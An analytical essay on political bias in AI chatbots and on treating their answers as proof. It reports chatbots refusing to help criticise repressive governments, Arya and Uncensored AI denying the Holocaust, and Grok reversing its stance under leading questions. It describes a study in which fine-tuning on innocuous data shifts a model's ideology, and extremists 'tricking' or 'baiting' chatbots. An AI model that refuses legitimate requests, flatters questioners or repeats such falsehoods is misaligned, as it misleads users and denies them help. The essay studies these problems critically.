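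That autumn, the US government's America.gov chatbot cited official records confirming that Joe Biden won the 2020 election. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump 'Super Intelligent' AI Tool Stated Biden Won the 2020 Election* (2026), the chatbot later became unavailable and reportedly stopped answering some political questions. The timing suggests that someone restricted it, though a technical fault could look the same from outside.

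Makers do not control every answer. *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in November Grok criticised Musk for his friendly exchanges with a Nazi on X. A chatbot isn't right just because it disagrees with its owner, and Grok had made false accusations against Musk three months earlier. Musk's opponents might still be tempted to treat the November reply as a confession, as Torba's followers treated the July posts.

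### Do mainstream chatbots do the same?

Torba and Musk both argue that mainstream chatbots already carry political values and that their own chatbots offer a correction. Roose describes the same complaint among many American conservatives in *The Chatbot Culture Wars Are Here*. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that Musk has advertised Grok as the chatbot least compromised by liberal dogma, and has shared research placing it closer to the political centre than its rivals. According to The New Republic, when Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it also claimed that the leading models leaned left, and boasted that Llama's lean was "comparable to Grok".

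Yuksel, Catalbas and Oc (2025), in *Language-Dependent Political Bias in AI*, gave ChatGPT and Gemini a political questionnaire in 14 languages and found that both leaned liberal and left, by amounts that varied with the language. Mainstream companies also write instructions for their chatbots. In 2023 Microsoft told its Sydney chatbot to "respectfully decline" jokes that could hurt a group of people. Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how its models should behave. According to Lawfare, such documents affect a model's training data, the examples used to fine-tune it and the behaviour the company rewards.

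Mainstream models can also be unfair in ways that have little to do with left and right. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, asked models to write flyers and poems criticising governments. The models refused 14% of requests about permissive countries and 34% of requests about repressive ones. People living under repressive governments were therefore less likely to get help criticising them.

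Arya's answer about the Holocaust is still worse than ChatGPT's. An instruction to decline hurtful jokes limits what a chatbot will write without dictating its answer on how many people the Nazis murdered. Gab's instruction dictates that answer, and it would be the same whatever the archives contained. xAI's line about media bias falls somewhere between the two, because it told the model which evidence to discount but did not dictate a conclusion.

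Political questionnaires don't support Torba's case either. They ask largely about values, so a model's score, whether left-leaning, right-leaning or centrist, does not show whether its facts are right. Grok was supposedly near the centre and still gave the replies about the Holocaust.

The makers' argument is stronger when the answer depends on values. A progressive who posts ChatGPT's opinion on immigration as if it were neutral also overlooks the choices its maker made. Anthropic and OpenAI publish such choices, which lets people criticise them but does not make the chatbots neutral.

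### What a published system prompt leaves out

xAI's decision to publish its prompts had some value. In May 2025, outside experts could only guess what had changed. In July, reporters could read the new instructions and see when xAI took one of them out.

But a reader can't check whether the published text is the text the chatbot is using. People began publicly discussing the outdated instruction that xAI blamed for the Hitler posts only after the company described it, four days later. A chatbot can also have several system prompts. 404 Media found that Grok's website was exposing the prompts for its personas, including one that told the model to be "a crazy conspiracist" who spends a lot of time on 4chan and watches InfoWars videos. A screenshot of that persona's answer could pass for an ordinary Grok reply if the user cropped out the setting.

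Readers can't tell from a published prompt how it affects the chatbot's answers, even if the prompt is authentic and complete. A cautious editor might well approve an instruction that says to make politically incorrect claims only if they are well substantiated, but someone has to run the model with and without that instruction to learn its effect. The posts under discussion and the web pages the chatbot retrieves also affect the answer, and neither appears in the published prompt.

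### Training on harmless-looking data

A company can also change a model's politics through training, which doesn't show in the system prompt. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) tested how little it takes. The researchers wrote 200 economics questions and had Claude Opus 4 answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced standpoint. The answers were dry and factually defensible, mentioned no parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's moderation checks. The researchers then fine-tuned separate copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set of answers and asked them about other subjects.

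Another copy of GPT-4.1 scored the political lean of every answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The shift is the average score after fine-tuning minus the average before, so a negative number means a move to the right. Graham and his colleagues also tried fine-tuning sets that a business might use.

| Fine-tuning data | Number of examples | Average shift on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.186 |
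| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.168 |
| Right-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | −0.135 |
| Left-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | +0.131 |
| Workplace advice with a focus on diversity | 50 | +0.152 |

The political shifts extended to criminal justice, the environment and even holiday planning. Models trained on the balanced economics answers also moved slightly to the right. When asked about Charles Murray, a political scientist known for his writing on race and IQ, a right-leaning model responded with the claim that genetic differences explained 70 to 80% of the gap between Black and white IQ scores. Before the fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 had given dismissive answers about his research. When a user requested the best case for violent revolution, the left-leaning economics model produced the argument that redistributing power typically requires violence or a credible threat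 of it.

Graham and his colleagues suspect that the model infers what kind of person would write the training answers and then applies that person's other opinions, though they have not established the cause. For example, people who favour free markets in training text may also tend to hold certain views on crime. Some of the effect could be shallower word association, because right-trained models also became more likely to choose "right" over "left" and "clockwise" over "counterclockwise" in questions about physical directions.

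Showing the original model five of the training answers in its prompt produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did on economics, but much less of it on other subjects. Three other models, two of them from companies other than OpenAI, scored the same answers, and their scores closely matched the original judge's. A multiple-choice version, which needed no judge, produced a similar pattern. The effect was smaller in Google's Gemma 3, at −0.04 for right-leaning economics and +0.09 for left-leaning. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary training data also weakened the effect, leaving a significant shift in two of ten subject areas for the right-leaning model and in all ten for the left-leaning one.

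The extreme answers deserve less weight than the average shifts. Most of them came from leading questions, and some of the change looks like a general loosening of safeguards. On a scale where 1 is most extreme, the right-leaning economics model's score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on questions probing hard-right views, but also from 0.11 to 0.31 on questions probing hard-left views. The experiment did not include reasoning models, and the researchers chose the subject areas.

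It also can't explain Grok's July posts, which xAI blamed on the prompt. Still, it makes one of Musk's earlier plans look riskier. In June 2025, Musk asked X users for "divisive facts" to train Grok on, meaning statements that were politically incorrect but true. The replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man. Removing the false ones would not necessarily have made the rest safe to train on, since the economics answers that moved GPT-4.1 were all defensible.

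## How do the answers spread, and what happens to those that disagree?

In 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources for reliability, found influencers on X posting screenshots from a chatbot called Uncensored AI to support conspiracy theories. The influencers, including Sulaiman Ahmed, Mike Engleman and Matt Wallace, had a combined 3.4 million followers.

Thomas and Schumann's Euronews report on the finding describes what each of the three posted. Ahmed asked the chatbot, "Who do you think killed Charlie Kirk?" It answered that the murder "reeks of a professional hit, likely orchestrated by Israeli intelligence or their proxies". There is no evidence of that, and US authorities have identified a 22-year-old from Utah as the alleged killer. Engleman posted an answer claiming that Democrats had rigged the 2020 presidential election through "mass illegal ballot harvesting". Wallace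 said he had asked the chatbot to analyse two attempts to assassinate Donald Trump, and that it had suggested "ties to a government program". The authorities attribute both attempts to lone attackers.

The Polish broadcaster TVP Info notes that such posts presented the answers as AI "analyses", although the chatbot gave no evidence for them. Ahmed had asked only for an opinion, and the reply included the word "likely". The chatbot had no access to the police investigation, so it could only guess or repeat what other people had written.

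Euronews ran its own tests of Uncensored AI on European subjects. When asked whether the "great replacement" was real, the chatbot called it a "documented policy" and "engineered population transfer". It said that the Holocaust was a lie, that no gas chambers had been found at Auschwitz and that Hitler had only wanted to deport Jews to Madagascar. When asked whether the EU manipulates elections in its member states, it answered that the EU "rigged them with surgical precision", called the reader a sheep and told them to wake up. Most answers were similar, often with swearing. Occasional replies were sober, but an influencer who got one could have asked again.

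Two entrepreneurs founded Uncensored AI in Omaha, Nebraska, in 2023 and market it as a source of unfiltered information. Its abusive style suggests that someone told the model to talk like a conspiracy theorist, as Gab did with Arya. But nobody has published Uncensored AI's system prompt, and the company did not respond to Euronews.

NewsGuard has an interest in the matter because it offers its own chatbot, which answers only from news sites that NewsGuard rates as reliable. Conservatives also accuse NewsGuard of partisanship. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, found that 20 of NewsGuard's executives and advisers had given money to Democratic candidates between 2015 and 2022, and 6 to Republicans. A political leaning could have affected which influencers NewsGuard looked at, so its finding does not show that the right uses chatbots this way more than the left. Such a leaning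 casts less doubt on the chatbot answers NewsGuard reported, since Euronews got similar answers independently.

Mainstream chatbots would have been less useful to the three influencers. In August 2026 NPR and NewsGuard tested such chatbots on false claims from foreign propaganda, and the chatbots mostly rebutted the claims. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), they failed less often than search engines, even though NPR counted a search as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page was false. Someone who wants support for a conspiracy theory therefore has a reason to choose a specialised chatbot, and followers who see only "an AI" in the post may not know that the choice matters.

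### What a screenshot leaves out

Ahmed's screenshot shows one question and one answer, but not whether earlier messages had pushed the chatbot towards that answer. Many chatbots also let users save instructions that apply to every conversation, such as a request to answer in the voice of a sceptic, and the screenshot would not show these either.

The version of the model is often missing too. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about false claims circulating online and identified 39 major errors in the first five months of its test. OpenAI and Google objected that the answers depend on which version someone uses and how they access it. The objection serves the companies' interests, but it is correct, and it applies equally to a screenshot labelled only "ChatGPT". Some of the chatbots in the test were also giving corrected answers within days, often citing Full Fact's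 articles, so a reader can't tell from an undated screenshot whether the chatbot still gives the same answer.

Answers that the user discarded are the hardest omission to detect. Suppose a chatbot gives the wanted answer to a question one time in ten. In ten independent attempts, a user has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting that answer at least once, and in twenty attempts about an 88% chance. A screenshot of it would look the same as one from a chatbot that gave this answer every time.

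Screenshots are also easy to fake. Web browsers include programmers' tools that let a user retype the text on a page, so anyone can turn a chatbot's rebuttal into an endorsement and take a screenshot. A user can also tell the chatbot to repeat a sentence word for word and crop out the instruction, which produces a genuine screenshot of a meaningless answer. The company that runs the chatbot could check a screenshot against its records, but outsiders can't.

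Readers also have trouble checking whether a quoted search engine summary is real. In September 2025, NewsGuard reported that pro-Kremlin sources were claiming that Charlie Kirk had been on Myrotvorets, a Ukrainian database of supposed enemies. The sources cited a Google AI summary stating that the database had added Kirk in 2024. NewsGuard searched the database and found no entry for him. A reader who repeated the Google search might get a different summary, which would not show whether the original was real.

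A shared link is better evidence than a screenshot. Several chatbots let users publish a conversation as a page on the company's site, where the text is much harder to alter and readers can usually see the earlier questions. The page still does not show the user's other attempts, and the user may be able to delete it after the claim has spread.

Grok's public replies on X are easier to check than either. They appear under Grok's own account, so readers can open the thread, see the exact question and ask Grok again. But when Wack and Warren tried in August 2026 to retrieve the posts that users had asked Grok about in January and February, 11.5% were no longer available. A reply of "yes, that's accurate" means little once the post it refers to is gone. Users can also screenshot a public reply, and most people who see the screenshot will not look for the thread.

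In *Can We Depend on Grok or Perplexity to 'Fact-Check' Posts on X?*, The Quint describes an Indian user who replied to critics of a post with a screenshot of a Grok answer that supported the post. Another user then asked Perplexity, which also answers questions on X.

### Grok as a public judge of claims

Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand studied fact-check requests to chatbots on X in *@Grok Is This True?* (2026). A later version of their study, which Wack and Warren cite, counts 1,555,275 English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. "@grok is this true?" was the most common message Grok received in its first six months on the network, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception.

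People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Users of both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, and both chatbots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Many Grok users must therefore see it reject claims from their own side.

To test Grok's accuracy, the researchers hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts. Grok's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers matched one another 59.3% of the time. The fact-checkers presumably disagreed because many posts are partly true or depend on missing context, so a mismatch with one of them doesn't necessarily mean Grok was wrong. With only 188 posts, the real figures could also differ by several percentage points. On average, Grok did about as well as another fact-checker, but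 the test can't show whether it does as well on claims about race or the Holocaust.

Asking a second chatbot often gives a different result. In the earlier version of the study, Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated, and on 13.6% one called the claim true and the other false. The Indian user's opponent therefore had a fair chance of getting a more favorable answer from Perplexity. When Wack and Warren had Perplexity rate a sample of posts from 2026, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. They counted only posts on which Grok had been definite and Perplexity could reach a conclusion, which probably explains much of the higher agreement.

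Grok does not confirm everything users show it. When it gave a plain verdict in Wack and Warren's data, it rated 51.4% of the posts true. It declined to rate only 2.1% of the posts it answered, so when users get an unwelcome answer, Grok has usually contradicted them rather than declined to answer.

Grok's answers often give readers little to check. Fewer than a third named or linked a source, and 9.8% gave no basis for the verdict. In October 2025, users asked Grok about protest footage that the American channel MSNBC had shown, and it wrongly dated the footage to 2017. It seems to have relied on a draft in Community Notes, where volunteers write corrections and X displays those that raters with differing views find helpful. Nobody had yet rated the draft, but Columbia Journalism Review reports that a screenshot of it was already spreading. *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature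 dependence on “fact Checking AI”*, an article on the debunking site That's Nonsense, reports that Grok gave the right year two days later. In the meantime, a user could have presented the draft and Grok's answer as independent sources, although the answer had probably come from the draft.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted photos during the Los Angeles protests of June 2025, and users cited answers from both Grok and ChatGPT as evidence that the photos were not what he said they were. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* (2025) reports that the answers were wrong and that Grok later corrected its answer.

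Very few people see a typical Grok reply. Bobek and colleagues found that X had displayed the median reply in their sample 44 times, and it had no likes, reposts or replies. They conclude that the person who asked is often the main reader. Most users (76.8%) asked only once in the sample. Those who asked more than once were challenging a view or seeking arguments for one in 18.6% of their requests, compared with 10.3% for people who asked once.

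The median does not reflect the few replies that reach far more people, and it does not count views of screenshots. A chatbot's answer mostly gets its audience from whoever reposts it. If an influencer posts a screenshot of a Grok reply that 44 people would otherwise have seen, it could reach a large share of the influencer's followers, who are likely to be sympathetic already.

The limits of X's Community Notes give people another reason to cite Grok. Grok can confirm that a disputed post is true, but X never displays notes that do so. Volunteers wrote 2,981 confirming notes on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample, and X showed none of them. Only 3.3% of the posts had a visible note, and the median one appeared 7.3 hours after someone had first asked Grok, which typically answered within a minute.

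### How white supremacists treat unwelcome answers

People who call on Grok in public also risk being contradicted. DFRLab, a research group that studies disinformation, describes one case in *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025). The uploader of a fake video that drew 6.8 million views dared doubters to ask Grok, and Grok contradicted the uploader. DFRLab also examined about 130,000 posts from the first days of that war and found many of Grok's other answers inaccurate or inconsistent. An uploader whom Grok contradicts could therefore truthfully call it unreliable, despite having told people to rely on it.

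The most detailed record of how extremists discuss AI comes from Telegram, a messaging app with public channels. Dean (2025), in *AI or Aryan Ideals?*, collected 850 posts about generative AI from 38 white supremacist channels, covering January 2018 to April 2024. Some posts engaged with AI in more than one way, so Dean counted 1,077 instances of engagement. Most of the practical uses were propaganda, and half of them involved AI-made images, such as racist memes and heroic pictures of SS soldiers.

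In 68 instances, white supremacists manipulated an AI tool and used its output as evidence for their beliefs. Dean divides these into "tricking", where the user gets an answer that seems to support a white supremacist idea such as racial segregation, and "baiting", where the answer makes the tool look liberal or hostile to white people. One user asked Microsoft's Bing for a picture of a traditional Viking family and got one of a Black family. The picture then went to a white supremacist channel, where it was used to support the great replacement theory, although it was only a poor answer to the request and was not evidence about immigration.

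Many of these posts included the exact prompt, so readers could get the same result themselves. A repeatable result looks more convincing than a lone screenshot and is better evidence of how the tool responds to that prompt. But sharing prompts also spreads the wording that works, and people are less likely to share prompts that failed to produce anything useful. In *AI or Aryan Ideals? Part Two* (2025), Dean reports that baiting posts often received hundreds of interactions on Telegram, and sometimes thousands.

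White supremacists could use an answer whether or not it agreed with them. When news stories described chatbots making racist or antisemitic remarks, posters were delighted, and one welcomed "another AI becoming… antisemitic (rational thinker)". When chatbots gave progressive answers, posters complained of a "clear preference for left wing views" or blamed a secretive elite that supposedly controls the technology. Stormfront members had similarly explained away unwelcome ancestry test results by accusing Jewish owners of rigging them.

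Posters complained about AI more often than they praised it. Dean counted 114 instances in which they described AI as a threat to white people or their movement, and another 62 in which they claimed sinister groups controlled it. They described it as good for white people or the movement in 78 instances. The largest group of negative posts, 199 instances, concerned threats to humanity in general, such as surveillance, and many people with no extremist views share that worry.

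Extremists also make use of chatbots' refusals. In *Global Far-Right Extremist Exploitation of Artificial Intelligence and Alt-Tech*, William Allchorn studied 18 far-right Telegram channels in Britain, the United States, Australia and New Zealand between October 2023 and February 2024. The British activist Tommy Robinson had circulated a screenshot in which a user tried to trick ChatGPT into a problematic discussion of pregnancy and gender roles. Robinson presented the result as evidence that ChatGPT's rules forbid ordinary talk about men and women. The screenshot gave his followers a grievance without a chatbot having to agree with him.

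Some groups in Allchorn's sample responded to the supposed bias by recommending other chatbots, such as RightWing GPT and Freedom & Truth GPT. Switching let them keep believing that an unbiased chatbot would agree with them, but it also meant choosing a chatbot for its conclusions.

Nobody has published a count of how often extremists cite chatbots as neutral authorities. Dean's 68 instances come closest, but they include image generators and come only from channels that had already posted about AI. They show that the practice existed and that it was much less common in those channels than making images. Allchorn estimates that AI of any kind probably came up in less than 1 or 2% of what the groups posted. Both studies ended before X users could tag Grok in a thread, which made it far easier to get a chatbot's answer in the middle of an argument. The large studies of Grok came later, but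 they did not identify which users belonged to extremist movements. The practice could be much more common today than it was on Telegram in 2024, or it could still be a small part of what extremists post.

### Quoting Grok against Musk

Opponents of extremism also cite chatbots. In early 2025 the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism (GPAHE), an American monitoring group, questioned Grok 3 about its owner and published the replies as *Elon Musk’s Own AI Thinks He’s “Dangerous”*. GPAHE asked whether it was dangerous for someone with Musk's reach to spread the great replacement theory. Grok at first defended Musk as "diagnosing a problem" about birth rates and migration.

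GPAHE then told Grok that Martin Sellner, an Austrian far-right activist, had never called for full-on violence but had inspired the man who murdered 51 Muslims in Christchurch, New Zealand. Grok now answered that it was "not a stretch" to say that Musk could inspire a similar attack. GPAHE also listed Musk's alleged antisemitism, hostility to unions and support for far-right ideas and parties, and asked whether these justified calling him a Nazi or a fascist. Grok replied that he fitted the "fascist mold" but did not say he was definitely a Nazi.

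To check that Grok was impartial, GPAHE asked whether it believed what it was saying or was only affirming the user's beliefs. Grok answered that it weighed the evidence and was "built to reason from the data". A sycophantic model could give the same assurance, so the answer doesn't show whether Grok was impartial. GPAHE had already seen Grok reverse its position after one leading question. To its credit, GPAHE published both the original answer and the question that changed it, which most people who post screenshots don't do.

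Quoting Grok against Musk makes sense as a challenge to Musk, who has called Grok "maximally truth-seeking". Anyone who accepts that description has to explain why Grok's criticism of him should not count. For everyone else, GPAHE's case depends on Musk's public posts and actions, which GPAHE could have cited without Grok.

In November 2026, Grok criticized Musk hours after he had consulted it himself. An account had used a meme to complain of "white guilt" and play down the Atlantic slave trade. Musk tagged Grok to ask whether the meme's claims were true, and Grok called them "mostly accurate". Another user then asked Grok whether Musk was replying to a Nazi account, and Grok said yes. Landymore treats the reply to Musk's critic as a telling rebuke from Musk's own chatbot, and Musk's exchange with the account as another example of his racism.

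Grok's answer about the account is easier to check than its answer about the meme. A reader can't tell from "mostly accurate" which of the meme's claims are accurate. In the other answer, Grok quoted the account's posts, including one that said being called a Nazi "feels like a compliment". Anyone can look for those posts on X, and if they are there, they support the description independently of Grok.

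## What does a chatbot's agreement prove?

Neutrality would not make a chatbot's answer true, although people who post such answers as proof usually stress that a machine has no side. A coin has no political views or career to protect, but tossing one would not show whether genes explain a gap in test scores.

People who argue from machine neutrality confuse neutrality with accuracy and independence. A neutral source has no stake in the answer and favours no side. An accurate source usually gets questions of this kind right. An independent source can reach the answer without repeating what somebody else wrote.

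### Why an expert's word counts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. He defines an expert as someone who holds many true beliefs about a subject and can use them to answer new questions. The definition doesn't require neutrality. In one of his examples, you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed and hear someone describe the passing traffic. You have reason to believe the description until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. You then lose that reason, even if the speaker has no motive to lie.

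Goldman treats bias as a reason for distrust. He cites a study of cancer drug research which found that 38% of reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Learning that a source is neutral removes this reason to doubt it, but gives no reason to think it is well informed.

He measures how strongly a person's opinion supports a claim by dividing the probability that they would believe the claim if it were true by the probability that they would believe it if it were false. For a coin flip, this ratio is 1, because heads is equally likely whether the claim is true or false.

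The same ratio shows when a second opinion adds nothing. A follower who accepts everything a guru teaches would accept the guru's mistakes too, so hearing from both is no better than hearing from the guru alone. Even a follower who agrees only 40% of the time adds nothing if that rate is the same for the guru's true and false beliefs. Likewise, when Google and Perplexity both gave 45.07 as Sierra Leone's average IQ, they were repeating Richard Lynn's figure, so their agreement added no evidence that it was correct.

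*When experts disagree* (2006) disputes the general principle and argues that Goldman's formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. The principle could fail if, for example, the follower had chosen this guru for a good record, because the choice would then be informative. A chatbot that compared sources and rejected the bad ones would also add evidence. Goldman allows for this when he counts a second opinion from someone who has critically tested the first person's reasons. But a chatbot that passes on a number from a ranking site has done no such testing.

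### Several chatbots, few opinions

Someone might ask several companies' chatbots the same question and count their agreement as independent confirmation. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this idea with nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people.

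If n models make mistakes that have an average correlation of r, they count as about n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas independent models would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, so their agreement was some evidence, but much weaker evidence than nine independent opinions would be.

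*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in other tests. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions and 42% on another. More accurate models had more errors in common. None of these questions were about race, and the overlap could be larger or smaller there. But the models learn from much of the same text.

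### The arithmetic of the best answer

Suppose a chatbot affirms a claim 80% of the time if the claim is true and 5% of the time if it is false. These invented figures describe a fairly good source. A user asks once and posts whatever answer comes back. The chatbot is 16 times as likely to affirm a true claim as a false one (80 ÷ 5), and Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief, multiplies the odds by that ratio. For a reader who gave the claim a 10% chance, an affirmative answer raises the odds from 1 to 9 to 16 to 9, which is a 64% chance.

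Suppose another user asks 60 times and posts only an answer that agrees with the claim. If the claim is false and the chatbot agrees with it 5% of the time, the chance of getting at least one such answer is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If the claim is true, the chance is practically 100%. Readers would see the post almost as often in either case, so it should hardly change their minds.

| Number of tries | Chance of at least one "yes" if the claim is false | Odds multiplied by | A 10% belief becomes |
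|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 16 | 64% |
| 5 | 23% | 4.4 | 33% |
| 10 | 40% | 2.5 | 22% |
| 20 | 64% | 1.6 | 15% |
| 60 | 95% | 1.05 | 10% |

Readers may see only the "yes" answers even if no single user is patient or dishonest. This happens if 60 people each ask once and only those who get a "yes" post it.

*Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* illustrates the problem with a coin that lands on one side two-thirds of the time, though nobody knows which. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If they decided beforehand to report those three flips, the chance that the coin favours heads rises from 50% to 89%. If they report every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the chance falls to 6%. Similarly, if a user published all 60 answers, three affirming the claim and 57 rejecting it, the answers would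 be evidence against the claim.

A selectively shared screenshot can still contain useful evidence. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, an essay on selective reporting published on Read the Sequences, warns against using the fact of selection to dismiss any argument one dislikes. If the chatbot's answer refers to a real document, readers can judge that document no matter how many times the user asked.

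### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that each try is independent and has the same chance of success. If a model always rejects a claim, asking sixty times won't produce a "yes". The user then has to change the wording, which can raise the chance of a "yes" much faster than repeating the question.

Even repeating the question honestly gives weaker evidence than the calculation might suggest. A second yes does not multiply the odds by 16 again, because both answers come from the same training and can contain the same mistake. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. In 77% of cases it gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 is an older model, and its more consistent answers were still somewhat more likely to be right. But repeated agreement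 mostly shows what a model tends to answer.

The 5% figure may be far too generous. Washington State University's *AI gets a D* describes an experiment in which the free version of ChatGPT judged whether research had supported 719 hypotheses from business journals. In 2025 ChatGPT, then running GPT-5 mini, correctly rejected only 16.4% of the unsupported hypotheses, so it must have affirmed about 84% of them. Even if it had affirmed every supported one, a "yes" would have multiplied the odds that a hypothesis was supported by only about 1.2, raising a 10% probability to about 12%. A stronger model may do much better, and a hypothesis that one study fails to support could still be true.

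The reader's starting belief matters as well. The evidence for the Holocaust is so extensive that the chance that it was fabricated is far below one in a million. Even if the chance were one in a million, the fairly good chatbot's honest agreement that it was fabricated would raise it to only 16 in a million.

### An admission against bias

A better argument for citing chatbots starts from their bias. If a model leans left and its maker trained it to avoid racist claims, it should affirm a hereditarian claim only when the evidence is overwhelming. People similarly find witnesses more believable when their testimony hurts their own side. This argument contradicts the one from machine neutrality, which assumes that the chatbot is unbiased.

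The argument works if the bias reduces false affirmations by a larger proportion than true ones. Suppose a reluctant model affirms the claim in 40% of tries if it is true and in only 1% if it is false. One honestly obtained "yes" would multiply the odds by 40 and raise a 10% belief to 82%, more than a "yes" from the less reluctant model would. But reluctance might instead halve both original rates, from 80% to 40% and from 5% to 2.5%. The ratio would still be 16, so the bias would add nothing to the value of the model's agreement.

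Selection weakens this evidence too, though more slowly. With the 40% and 1% figures, the best of 60 tries multiplies the odds by 2.2, and the best of 300 by only about 1.05. Few users would ask 300 times, but the members of a large forum could easily do so between them.

If a user tells a chatbot to write as a committed race scientist, it may affirm the movement's claim about as often when the claim is false as when it is true. Its answer is then almost no evidence for the claim, even if the user asked only once. It also isn't an admission, because the chatbot is playing an assigned role.

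Anyone who counts a reluctant model's agreement as evidence must also count its failure to agree. With the same figures, an answer that does not affirm the claim multiplies the odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.61, and lowers a 10% belief to about 6%. Believers in Tay's Law are therefore right that a biased model's denial is weak evidence, but wrong to give it no weight. A denial would be worthless only if the model were equally likely to deny the claim whether it was true or false, but then the model would also be equally likely to affirm it either way, so its agreement would be worthless too.

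### How far chatbots lean left

Many tests, including one by Yuksel and colleagues in 2025, support the premise that mainstream models lean left. In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six models political questions and counted how often each gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports the results.

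| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers. In one answer, GPT-5.5 gave only right-leaning arguments. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave even more left-leaning ones. Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones, which contradicts Torba's claim that its answers consistently lean right.

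The Decoder cautions that right-leaning positions on some of the Post's topics conflict with the scientific consensus. A model whose answers matched the evidence on those topics would look left-leaning. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that a single left-right scale is not enough to describe a model's politics. They found closed commercial models markedly more progressive on cultural questions than models with downloadable weights.

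Results from Europe are milder. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes an analysis of about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 Swedish political issues. Five models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok, the sixth, deviated on migration, crime and gender. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that popular models were centrist or left of centre in a test based on a Danish voting guide. The centre of Swedish or Danish politics may well count as left-wing in the United States, so these findings can be consistent with the Post's.

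How researchers ask a question also changes the result. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises a TechCrunch story about a test in which two models had to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American races, without hedging. GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92%. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

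ChatGPT behaved very differently in ordinary accounts. In *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026), 160 Americans asked it about the midterm elections a few days before the vote. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. When ChatGPT could draw on its memory of earlier conversations, its answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. That shift is small, but a conservative user's ChatGPT may be slightly less left-leaning than published tests imply.

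*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that a model's score on a political test reflects both its own leaning and how it adjusts its answers to suit whoever seems to be asking. The choice of questions also affects the score. If a model leans left partly because it infers that the questioner is a left-leaning researcher, it may be less reluctant to agree with a user who sounds like a white nationalist.

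A model's political lean can even change direction with the subject. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compares biographies of 1,614 American politicians on Grokipedia and Wikipedia. Software that estimates an author's politics rated nine in ten Republican biographies as more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, but only about half of the Democratic ones. It rated the most liberal politicians' biographies as further left on Grokipedia. Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters, though their software can't fully distinguish text that takes a side from text that describes one.

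None of these tests measured how often a model affirms false claims about race, and the admission argument depends on that rate. A model can lean left on taxes and still repeat Lynn's scores. To take an extreme example, Arya leaned left in the Post's test. By this argument, its Holocaust denial would count as an admission against its own bias, even though Gab had reportedly instructed it to call the Holocaust exaggerated.

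### If models are usually right

A defender of chatbot citations can concede all this and point out that models now answer most factual questions correctly. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports a February 2026 test in which six chatbots answered 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day news. Gemini 3 Flash scored 95.6% and Grok 4 95.0%. Grok's verdicts on posts also match a fact-checker's about as often as fact-checkers' verdicts match one another. By Goldman's standard, a record like this gives people some reason to believe a source, whatever its politics.

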